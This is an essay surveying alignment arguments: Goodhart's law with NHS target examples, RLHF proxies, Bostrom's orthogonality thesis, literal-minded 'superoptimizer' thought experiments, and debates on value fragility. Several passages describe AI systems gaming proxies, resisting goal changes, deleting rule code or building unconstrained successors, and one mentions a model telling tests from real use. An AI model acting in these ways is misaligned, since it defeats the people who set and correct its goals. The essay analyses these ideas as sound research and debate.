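# Optimisers pursuing goals that humans endorse: capability, choice of values and outcomes

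## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Makers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems give them goals, and alignment researchers try to make those goals match what people intend. Suppose engineers build a machine that is better than any person at reaching goals, and they tell it to make people happy, a goal hardly anyone would object to. The machine might find treatments for depression, company for lonely people and shorter routes to work. It might also add a mild euphoric drug to the water supply or, if its makers measure happiness by survey, get people to tick higher numbers. Which of these happens depends on exactly what the engineers specified and how capable the machine is.

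One question about this case is whether the machine produces more of the stated good than people do, and another is whether the result is good by the values people hold. The answers can differ. With the drug in the water, reported happiness might rise further than any government has ever raised it, and most people would still call the outcome a disaster. A cautious machine might barely change reported happiness and do no harm. Both questions compare the machine with people, who neglect their neighbours, pass bad laws and disagree about what happiness is, so a machine with a flawed goal could fall well short of the ideal and still do better than they do.

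### The machine, its goal and the measure

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or outcomes because they score highly on some objective. A chess program is one, and a ministry that moves money around to hit a target behaves much like one. Capability is how well an optimiser can bring about whatever its objective ranks highly, even if that objective is foolish.

An endorsed value, such as happiness, is a good that people say they approve of or would approve of after reflection. These two senses often differ. For example, many people approve of a punishment until they learn what it involves.

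The machine receives the specified objective, which is the goal as its makers expressed it in words, code, data or a reward signal. For happiness, that could be the average answer to a daily survey question on a scale from 0 to 10. This average is a proxy, a specified objective that stands in for what people care about but matches it imperfectly. Much of what people value is hard to measure except by proxy. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article on England's public health service, distinguishes "dials" such as waiting times from a larger group of imperfect measures such as mortality, which produce false positives and false negatives. For a still larger group of things, including the clinical quality of much of health care, there are no usable data.

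Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system pushes outcomes towards high scores on the specified objective. A manager who looks at a happiness survey once a year applies very little, while a machine that searches a million plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted score applies a lot. The optimiser's results are judged against the human baseline, which is what people achieve for the same good, by the same measure, without the optimiser. A machine under which the average survey answer rises from 6 to 8 has added 2 points only if the average would have stayed at 6 without it.

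Developers of today's language models rarely specify a goal as a single formula. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

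Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The score can differ from what is good for people, either because they prefer an answer that is bad for them or because the reward model mispredicts what they prefer. A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that the preferences are noisy and may differ from person to person.

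RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Sonnet 5 describes training towards the values in a written constitution, and the company also engages workers to choose between answers. The specified objective of such a model is therefore partly a document and partly a large set of human choices, and it cannot be found in a single line of code.

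### Why a cleverer machine need not have better goals

A machine that could outdo people at everything might also work out that they did not mean the drug in the water, but it would not necessarily act on what they meant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or, equally, to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

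One objection is that enough intelligence would give a machine true moral beliefs, and that these beliefs would move it to act well. Bostrom has several replies. David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. If he was wrong, a strong enough standing desire might still override the machine's moral beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them. Its make-up might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

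Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still plan superbly, and Bostrom's definition requires only skill at planning. Somebody who believes in objective moral truths can therefore accept the thesis. One could still doubt that planning skill at the level needed to run human affairs can exist without some responsiveness to moral reasons, and the definition alone does not resolve that doubt.

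The thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because Bostrom claims only that the combinations are logically possible. He allows for some constraints: a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis doesn't establish how likely a machine trained on human writing and judgements is to end up with a bizarre goal, or how hard it would be to give it a decent one. But it does mean that more capability can't be relied on to fix a bad objective, so the choice of values has to be addressed separately.

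Capability still matters to that answer. If designers succeed in setting a machine's goal, Bostrom expects a more intelligent machine to pursue it more resourcefully, whether the goal is well or badly chosen. He adds that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. The makers of a very capable machine might find a mistake harder to undo than ministers do, who can drop a bad target after a few years. The makers might also fail to instil the goal they specified, a problem that alignment researchers call inner alignment and treat separately from the choice of goal.

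### What happens when a measure becomes a target

From 2000 the British government set a target that patients in England should be able to see a family doctor, or general practitioner (GP), within 48 hours, and it attached money to the target. By 2005, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019), data from the practices showed that 99.9% of patients could get an appointment in time, but only 74% of patients reported seeing a doctor within 48 hours. Some practices had held back appointments they used to offer for later dates, and patients had trouble booking more than three days ahead.

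Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in 1975, about the control of money and credit. The GP case fits the law well, though the damage was partial. The Health Foundation reports that patients got slightly faster appointments at practices that adopted the booking system promoted alongside the target, but they were little or no more satisfied and may have been less likely to see the doctor they preferred. So the policy probably delivered a little more of the stated good, but it is doubtful whether patients were better off. How much more it delivered is hard to say, because neither the 99.9% nor the 74% measures the share of patients seen within 48 hours before the target began.

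The law has at least four mechanisms behind it, in the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, needs nothing more than an inexact measure. Write the score as

M = G + noise,

where G is the amount of the true goal. Anyone who picks the highest scores picks partly for G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent, follow normal curves centred on zero and vary equally, a plan that scores 4 contains on average 2 units of the good, and a plan that scores 8 contains 4. Harder selection still brings more of the good here. It just falls further and further short of what the score promises.

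The remaining mechanisms can be worse. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, survey answers may track happiness fairly well among ordinary people but not at all among drugged ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of agents, notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a teacher who wants pupils to learn simply raises their grades. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras.

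AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores highly on its specified objective in a way its designers did not intend. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so AI makes these effects especially critical.

"Law" is too strong a word, however. The London School of Economics summarises research by its professor Bevan, which found that targets backed by sanctions can work when they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate. Examples include hospital waiting times and ambulance response times. Where a target is only a proxy, as in policing, pressure to meet it can make performance worse. The GP target also concerned waiting times, but the practices supplied the data themselves and the collection method was flawed, so how something is measured seems to matter as much as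 what is measured. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, once gaming sets in, neither government nor the public can tell which of four outcomes lies behind a target that organisations report as met, and all is well in only one of them.

### Three ways an endorsed goal can fail

Goodhart's law concerns the gap between a measure and a good. Some goals would cause trouble even if nobody ever had to measure them.

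A goal can be incomplete or wrongly weighted. The 48-hour target rewarded speed and left out the chance to see a familiar doctor, which matters far more to some patients. In such a case, people want the stated good but also want other things, and a strong optimiser will give those up wherever that raises its score. A fuller specification helps, at least in principle.

A goal can also be harmful in itself. If a society sincerely approves of persecuting heretics, a better optimiser would produce more persecution, and a more accurate test for heresy would make the harm worse. Goodhart's law does not cover this case, because the measure and the goal may match perfectly. People endorse the value in the sense that they say they approve of it, and we can only hope that they would stop approving after reflection.

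Some goals have no settled meaning. Fair pay can mean equal pay, pay according to need or pay according to contribution, and no employer can deliver all three to people who differ in both need and contribution. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems in giving values to machines. An optimiser given the goal of fair pay has to use some definition of it, and whoever chooses that definition settles a question that other people thought was still open. Happiness is also ambiguous, since it can mean pleasant feelings from hour to hour or satisfaction with one's life as a whole. A machine that pursued only happiness, in either sense, would leave out much else that people care about.

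### What each kind of evidence can show

People can use a thought experiment, such as one about a machine that maximises only pleasure, to see what a goal implies when it is fully pursued. Many find that they do not accept the goal after all, but the exercise gives no evidence about how likely anyone is to build the machine. Philosophical argument can identify the premises behind a claim such as value fragility, the view that a small error in the specified values can lose most of the value of a strongly optimised outcome. Whether real machines satisfy those premises is partly a question of fact.

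El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often the two differ by a very large amount. Depending on that tail, further optimisation may be useless for the goal or harmful to it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) continues this work by formally describing effects of different strength. These theorems are certain only about models. Nobody can derive the tail for health or happiness from the mathematics, and data on it are scarce because it consists of rare and extreme cases.

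In a training experiment, researchers can increase the optimisation pressure and compare the proxy with a better measure of the good, which is seldom possible in real life. The weakness of such experiments is extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its models were not powerful enough to actively manipulate the proxy, and that its results may not hold for systems that are. Simulations, such as one in which a model runs an imaginary business, come closer to open-ended goals without putting real customers at risk. Their value depends on models behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

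Direct comparisons of machines with human decision makers provide a human baseline, which most other evidence lacks. They need a task narrow enough for both to attempt and a measure that everyone accepts, so they address the first of the two questions better than the second. Deployed products affect large numbers of real people, but companies decide what to measure and publish, and so much changes at once that outsiders struggle to isolate the effect of the objective. History, surveys and psychology are the best sources on goals that are harmful or have no settled meaning, because the fault lies in what people endorse, whether or not a machine pursues it. These sources record what people did with the means they had, so we can only infer how much further a stronger optimiser would have taken the same goals.

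## Thought experiments: a machine that maximises one moral theory

Philosophers often test a moral theory by looking for a case in which obeying it would be plainly wrong. A strict duty to keep promises, for instance, might oblige someone to walk past a car crash victim to keep a lunch date with a friend. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They apply this method to machines by asking what would happen if somebody gave a single moral theory to an optimiser of almost unlimited power.

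Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable "Golem Genie" that announces it will return in fifty years. On that day somebody must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe without exception. If nobody has one ready, the genie will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Nobody can amend the principles afterwards. The genie is named after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories follows its orders so exactly that it polishes a dish until the dish is as thin as paper.

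The genie has two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower lets it reshape the world by methods nobody expected. Literalness means it acts only on precise specifications, without the common sense people use to fill in what a speaker left out. The genie is dangerous only because it has both, since an owner can stop a literal-minded servant with ordinary powers after it ruins a dish, and a genie with unlimited powers and good common sense might do what people had in mind.

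Muehlhauser and Helm think that a sufficiently advanced machine would resemble the genie. They call it a "machine superoptimizer", meaning only that it is very good at achieving its goals, because the word "intelligence" leads people to expect other good qualities. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may turn out more moral than we are, partly because people with higher IQs tend to commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm answer that this pattern has to do with human minds and societies, and a machine may share neither.

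That definition already implies that the machine outdoes people. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* similarly counts a machine as more intelligent than humans only if it achieves goals more effectively than they can. So in most of these stories, the machine produces more of the stated good because the storyteller has assumed that it does. Readers can still judge whether they would want the result.

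### Pleasure

Hedonistic utilitarians hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain ultimately matter, and that we should bring about the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. A machine with this goal would have limited matter and energy, and human bodies use a lot of both to produce rather little pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the machine might fill its surroundings with copies of the smallest possible mind, each replaying the most pleasurable experience there is.

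The outcome depends on the definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm cite neuroscientists who think that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. If the designers tell the machine to maximise this gloss in humans, humans survive. The machine could use drugs or surgery to make everything they sense feel wonderful, or it could rewire them to get the full gloss from one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

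If the designers instead count any reward signal as pleasure, whether in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny programs and have each set its signal to the highest number it can hold. The machine would again outdo people at raising the measure, but it is doubtful that anyone would feel anything. Reward signals may track pleasure well enough in creatures with brains but not at all in a program that only stores a number, which would make this a case of extremal Goodhart.

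Most readers dislike all of these worlds. Nobody in them has friends, learns anything or decides how to live, and Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that we value more than pleasure. No humans are left in the first and last worlds. In the middle one, everybody is as happy as a human body allows, but readers still recoil from it, much as many people would refuse to plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which supplies pleasant delusions for life.

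Some hedonistic utilitarians, however, accept the outcome. On their view, if pleasure is what matters, a universe packed with it is the best one possible, and our horror may only show how attached we are to our own kind. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) quotes a passage in which Bostrom considers what to do if they are right. He suggests turning almost the whole accessible universe into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. One galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, would be kept for humans and other animals, leaving a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure.

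Under this compromise, the hedonist would give up about one part in a hundred billion, and everybody else would get nearly all they could hope for. But the compromise only works if the designers put the exception into the goal. A machine with the pure goal would convert the last galaxy as well, since that still adds a little to the total.

### Suffering and desire

A machine whose final goal is to minimise human suffering would, it seems, look for a painless way to kill everyone. This would achieve its goal completely, because without humans there is no human suffering. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart made this point against negative utilitarianism, the view that our duty is to reduce suffering.

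Any definition on which only a living person can suffer leads the machine to end people's lives, so better neuroscience would not help. The fault is that the machine's score gives no weight to anything good in those lives. When less capable agents pursue the same goal, they produce anaesthetics and hospices, which most people are glad to have.

Muehlhauser and Helm predict that it would be easier for a machine built to satisfy people's desires to change those desires than to fulfil them. They count a desire as satisfied only if what the person wants actually happens, so the machine can't succeed by lying. Another difficulty is that a person's preferences can be incoherent. If a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, he will prefer a different drink whichever one he gets. Different people's desires can also conflict. If two candidates each want to win the same election,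 the machine can satisfy at most one of them by arranging the world, but it can satisfy both by altering them so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground.

In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) describes a related risk for machines that learn their own goals, which he calls "thinkful wishing". In this reverse of wishful thinking, the learner adjusts what it values to fit the world as it is, like someone who decides that he never wanted the grapes he couldn't reach. Petersen worries that a system able to revise its goals in light of what it observes will drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy, since changing a goal is one way to satisfy it.

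Whether the rewiring works depends on which desires the specification counts. If it counts the desires people have after the machine has acted, rewiring works very well. If it counts the desires they have today, rewiring mostly fails, because the candidates' original wish to win still counts and nearly everyone today would also object to the surgery. But the machine would then go on serving today's desires after people had changed their minds for good reasons. What a parent wanted at twenty, for example, may be a poor guide to what they want at forty. Designers would need a way to distinguish changes of mind that people approve of from those the machine has engineered, and telling the machine to satisfy people's desires doesn't make that distinction.

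### Rules instead of goals

Designers could give the machine rules instead of something to maximise. The novelist Isaac Asimov proposed three laws for robots in 1942, the first of which forbids harming a human being or allowing a human being to come to harm, and he wrote many stories about how the laws go wrong. Rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation. Even a single rule can be impossible to keep, for example when every available action, including doing nothing, harms somebody.

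Muehlhauser and Helm think a superoptimizer makes these old problems worse. If the designers place the rules outside the machine's goals, as limits on what it may do, the rules become obstacles to those goals and the machine has a reason to get around them. It might delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without them. If avoiding harm is instead part of the goal, the designers must define "harm" and "human", and defining harm as pain in the nervous system leads to the same problems as the pleasure machine.

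The machine is less clearly better than people here. It might follow the letter of a precise rule more reliably, since people break rules out of anger, laziness or greed. But it could easily serve the rule's purpose less well, because officials often ignore a rule when they see that it makes no sense in a particular case. The argument about rules outside the goal also assumes that the machine pursues its goal without restraint in every respect its designers forgot. The thought experiment can't confirm that engineers will build such machines this way.

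### The smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also distrusted rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes in Asimov's laws, as a lawyer might, and proposed that machines should love humans instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as the basis of their values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it.

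Hibbard himself warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 7 out of 10 and a tenth has a happiness of 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 if the tenth person dies. Hibbard's model was a mother's love, which values each child and puts effort where a child needs it, but he did not give a formula for it.

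Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading figure in early work on AI risk, thought the plan would fail in another way. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as predicting that such a machine would be satisfied by a drug he named "euphoride", or by quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that the machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical power to replace humans. Tests at that stage would look fine because pleasing people is a weak machine's best way of producing smiles.

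Yudkowsky later asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley in the same class, and whether the galaxy would end up covered in such pictures. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this self-contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

He is right that the machine could tell them apart, but it could still count both as smiles. A set of photographs of smiling and frowning people contains no microscopic mannequins, so "a happy human being" and "anything with this shape" both fit every example. Muehlhauser and Helm retell a story, of uncertain origin, about an army that trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well at first but failed on a later set of pictures. Someone then noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were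 taken on a sunny day and the rest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The plan would fail even if the machine could detect human smiles flawlessly. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, recalls Bostrom's point that a machine with the goal of making us smile could paralyse our facial muscles. This would produce smiles more effectively than any comedian could, but hardly anyone would call the people happy.

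Hibbard moved away from faces, and by 2008 his idea was that machines would learn to recognise people's "long-term life satisfaction", as he describes in a 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky sketches how such repairs tend to progress, from smiles to pleasure, then to happiness, to "true happiness" and finally to telling the machine to do what we mean. Each step removes some bad outcomes but makes the goal harder to write down.

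### Would it not know better?

Many people react to all of these stories as Hibbard does. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, goes further and argues that such scenarios are logically incoherent, so we can dismiss them as extremely implausible. On this view, a machine that can outwit humanity must understand people very well, so it must know that nobody who asked for happiness meant this.

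The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being motivated by it. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, describes a machine that makes as many tiny titanium cubes as it can. It may know everything about happiness, including why humans care about it, but none of that knowledge leads to more cubes. Similarly, a con artist can know exactly what his victim hopes for and use it against her.

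The reply works if the machine's goal is fixed and separate from what it knows, but some philosophers doubt that a general intelligence could be like that. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a machine can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win once somebody has switched it off, but it can never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that the machine can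 reason about so much else but not about whether its goal matters.

Häggström answers that the machine can consider the thought and reject it. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false. If it means something else, such as "leads to fewer breaches of the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that the thought is true and respond, in his words, "Yes, but so what". The machine can also reflect on its goal, but its present goal is the only standard it has for judging a replacement. A paperclip-making machine that considers switching to protecting ecosystems will ask which choice leads to more paperclips.

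A paperclip maximiser might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain, if it does. Changing the goal would then serve the old one. He therefore claims only that a machine of this kind rarely changes its goal for any other reason.

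People sometimes give up an aim because they come to see it as worthless, and Müller and Cannon take this as evidence that intelligence includes the ability to do so. Häggström replies that people are often confused about what they want. Neither explanation seems enough to predict how a machine would behave, since it might or might not resemble us in this respect, depending on how its makers built it.

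Others hope that the machine would discover moral truths and act on them. Häggström notes that this would require objective moral truths to exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn them, and knowledge of them to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each had an even chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Häggström is sceptical that they all hold, but he admits that his argument for stable goals is somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have the kind of goal that moral truth would overturn.

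Even then, people might not like the result. If hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true, a machine that discovers this has strong moral reasons to turn us into hedonium. Müller and Cannon think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. They also accept that a purely instrumental machine could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection is to the argument that superintelligence threatens extinction, and it leaves the concern about a literal-minded optimiser largely unanswered.

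Petersen argues for a good outcome from different premises. He points out that almost any goal is too complicated to write out in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. The machine therefore has to learn what its goal is, and Petersen thinks it would do so by looking for the interpretation that best fits its other beliefs and aims. To plan at all, it must treat its later versions as partners in the same project. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a later version and a separate successor, or between an earlier version and the people who designed it. The designers' intentions, and the aims of the people who shaped the designers, therefore also bear on what the machine's goal is. Petersen suggests that weighing all these aims against one another comes close to ethical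 reasoning.

He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical in this way, and he exempts machines with simple goals, such as one told to make clips of an exact alloy, shape and size. In his later paper he calls the argument "pretty cold" comfort. The argument's weakest step is probably the one from predecessors to goals. A machine may need to know its designers' aims to understand its instructions, but knowing those aims does not mean it will adopt them.

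Understanding human values better would make a machine behave better if its goal referred to those values. Petersen discusses Bostrom's example of a machine that must realise the values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine has a reason to find out what that person cares about, and little reason to hurt anyone in the meantime, since that would probably violate those values. Its makers still have to get it to pursue that goal and choose whose values go in the envelope.

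### Machines that read between the lines

Today's language models don't usually take requests as literally as a golem would. A manager who asks one how to make care home residents happier will normally get suggestions about visitors, music and better food, not sedatives. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted two machine ethicists who insisted in 2011 that there can be "no vagueness in the programming of a machine". People now routinely give machines vague instructions and mostly get sensible responses. The literalness assumption was wrong about how these systems interpret language.

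It may still apply to training by RLHF, where the score is only a proxy for what people intend. A model can correctly identify what a user needs and still have learned to give the answer that raters prefer. Models have become much better at inferring intentions from words, but the gap between the score and the intention is a separate problem, which researchers can measure in training experiments.

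The other property, superpower, is mostly missing from such exchanges, because someone who reads advice before acting on it applies very little optimisation pressure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that alien motives, or slightly flawed human ones, would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term aims extremely hard. It argues that developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves far more room for error. This seems a fair answer to the Golem Genie as long as people keep asking for limited things, but it is weaker once an owner tells a capable system to increase some quantity as much as possible and stops checking how it does so.

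### How much to trust the reaction

If we would refuse even one world with the most pleasure possible, then pleasure is not all we value. Thought experiments are best used as counterexamples of this kind, which need not be realistic. But the refutation works only if we can trust our refusal. Muehlhauser and Helm call their cases "intuition pumps", but later in the same paper they cite experiments in which smells too faint to notice shifted people's moral judgements. A hedonist can fairly ask why our reaction to a trillion blissful minds, which nobody can picture, should be any more reliable. Our rejection of killing everyone to end their suffering looks safer, because people with very different moral views share it.

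Muehlhauser and Helm also admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would turn out badly. They name more than a dozen they did not examine, including rule utilitarianism, theories of virtue and Kant's ethics, and invite readers to test these in the same way. Most of the goals they did examine are based on a single quantity.

The stories also don't show how likely any of this is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers on AI risk for defending the modest claim that a clever machine could have almost any goal, then relying on the much stronger claim that it would probably have a bad goal.

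The stories also leave out what happens between a little optimisation and the maximum. A machine told to reduce suffering might spend decades curing diseases before killing people became the best way to reduce it, or it might never get the chance to kill anyone. Each of these goals leaves out nearly everything people care about, so the bad endings don't show what would happen with a goal that included most of it and got one thing slightly wrong.

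## Philosophical arguments: how exact the values must be, and how well people do by their own

Yudkowsky thinks that a machine whose goal includes nearly everything people care about, but gets one thing wrong, could still produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. In his view, leaving out any one of several parts of human value would ruin all the rest. If the designers leave out boredom, our dislike of repetition, the machine might find the single best experience and replay it forever. If they leave out contact with reality, it might put everyone into something like Nozick's experience machine. If they leave out consciousness, it might create a brilliant civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

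In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes from these examples that, in general, extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. This is the strongest form of value fragility. Yudkowsky allows that some omissions would do less damage. But he also expects that if an exact description of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, about as much text as a long paragraph, and somebody began to alter it, the value of what the machine produced would fall rapidly.

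Carlsmith mentions an objection by Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples are unusual cases of "slightly different" values. Hardly anyone would call removing consciousness from a list of values a slight change, even though it removes only one item. A machine that gave friendship a tenth more weight relative to comfort than we do would also have slightly wrong values, and the examples give no reason to think that its future would be worthless.

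So a lot depends on how we measure "slightly". Suppose we could score every possible world from 0 to 100 by its true value, and the machine's scores were never off by more than 1 point. The machine picks the world it scores highest. It may underrate the best world by up to 1 point and overrate its own choice by up to 1 point, so its choice is at most 2 points worse than the best world, however hard it optimises.

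Value is fragile only if some errors are small in the worlds we know but large in others. Leaving out boredom could be such an error. No government or hospital can make anyone relive one perfect moment forever, so value systems with and without boredom would lead to the same decisions in most of the choices that governments and hospitals face today.

### Outside the familiar worlds

Carlsmith finds that the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility is extremal Goodhart, applied to two value systems that agree fairly well about familiar worlds but not about the many others that a very strong optimiser would search. A world's top score on the wrong values is then no evidence of its score on the right ones, so we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, where nobody would want to live.

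The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. All the trains go the same way from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who put rules first can all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would want very different things from a machine that could rebuild the world.

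Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because its defenders have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem about tails partly explains this for abstract models. The last step also seems too strong, because two scores can diverge without becoming unrelated. The world the machine ranks highest would then be disappointing but much better than a random one.

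Some differences in values do no harm, even when a machine pursues its goal to the extreme. Someone who wants there to be at least one paperclip will be content with a machine that makes as many as it can. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be content with it too, since paperclips don't suffer. Value fragility is a claim about people who want the world to be full of particular good things, and even for them, whether it holds depends on which things the machine gets wrong.

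### Other people as optimisers

The extremal Goodhart argument applies however small the difference in values is, so it should also apply between people. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future shaped by their ethics would have lost almost all its value. Hedonists might even disagree about exactly which experience is the most pleasant, and each would then see the others' ideal universe as a waste.

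Fragility is the claim that a world optimised for values slightly different from yours would be nearly worthless to you. Whether people's values would converge on reflection is a separate question. Two people who differ a little today might arrive at the same values after thinking for a thousand years, in which case fragility would not affect how they value each other's ideal worlds. They might also end up with slightly different values and, if fragility is false, still like each other's ideal worlds. Each would find the other's ideal world nearly worthless only if fragility is true and their values still differ after reflection.

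Carlsmith calls the hope that people's values would converge convenient and so far undefended. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI's beliefs will tend to become accurate because evidence corrects wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects its values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even ourselves a year from now, since a book or a love affair might change our values a little by then.

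He doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people, given complete power over the future, would create something far better than a world of paperclips. If extremal Goodhart isn't a serious problem between humans, he thinks, that may be a clue to how serious it is with various kinds of AI. A system trained on human writing could be no more wrong about our values than one person is about another's. But nobody has ever held such power, so the clue is only a judgement about what people would do with it, and dictators with much less power have a poor record.

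### How narrow the target is

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, approach exactness by asking how many of the futures open to humanity would be nearly as good as the best. Their benchmark is a future at the 99.99th percentile, meaning that only about one possible future in 10,000 would be better. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the benchmark, with extinction counting as zero. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts very few futures as mostly great, say under 1%, assuming that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. The more futures a view counts as mostly great, the more "easygoing" it is.

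Moorhouse and MacAskill define "half the value" in terms of gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best one if you would give it up for a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Most of us would refuse to give up any future that sounded wonderful for that coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

The test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances, war has ended, animals hardly suffer and the Earth is a natural paradise. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which such a world could fall far short of perfect without its inhabitants noticing.

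The future might treat digital minds as property, as we treat software now. If extra happy lives make the world better, its population might be billions of times too small. It might also be built on the wrong theory of wellbeing. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a future of blissful minds without them loses nearly all the value it could have had, but if only experience matters, a future full of friendship and learning wastes most of its resources. Often no cautious choice would satisfy every reasonable moral view.

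A lot then depends on whether value has a ceiling. On an unbounded view, the best achievable value grows in proportion to the resources available. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the very best uses of matter and energy produce far more value than almost all others. If so, size would not be enough either. They cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's memories of their own experiences are weak evidence about how much value the best use of a galaxy would produce.

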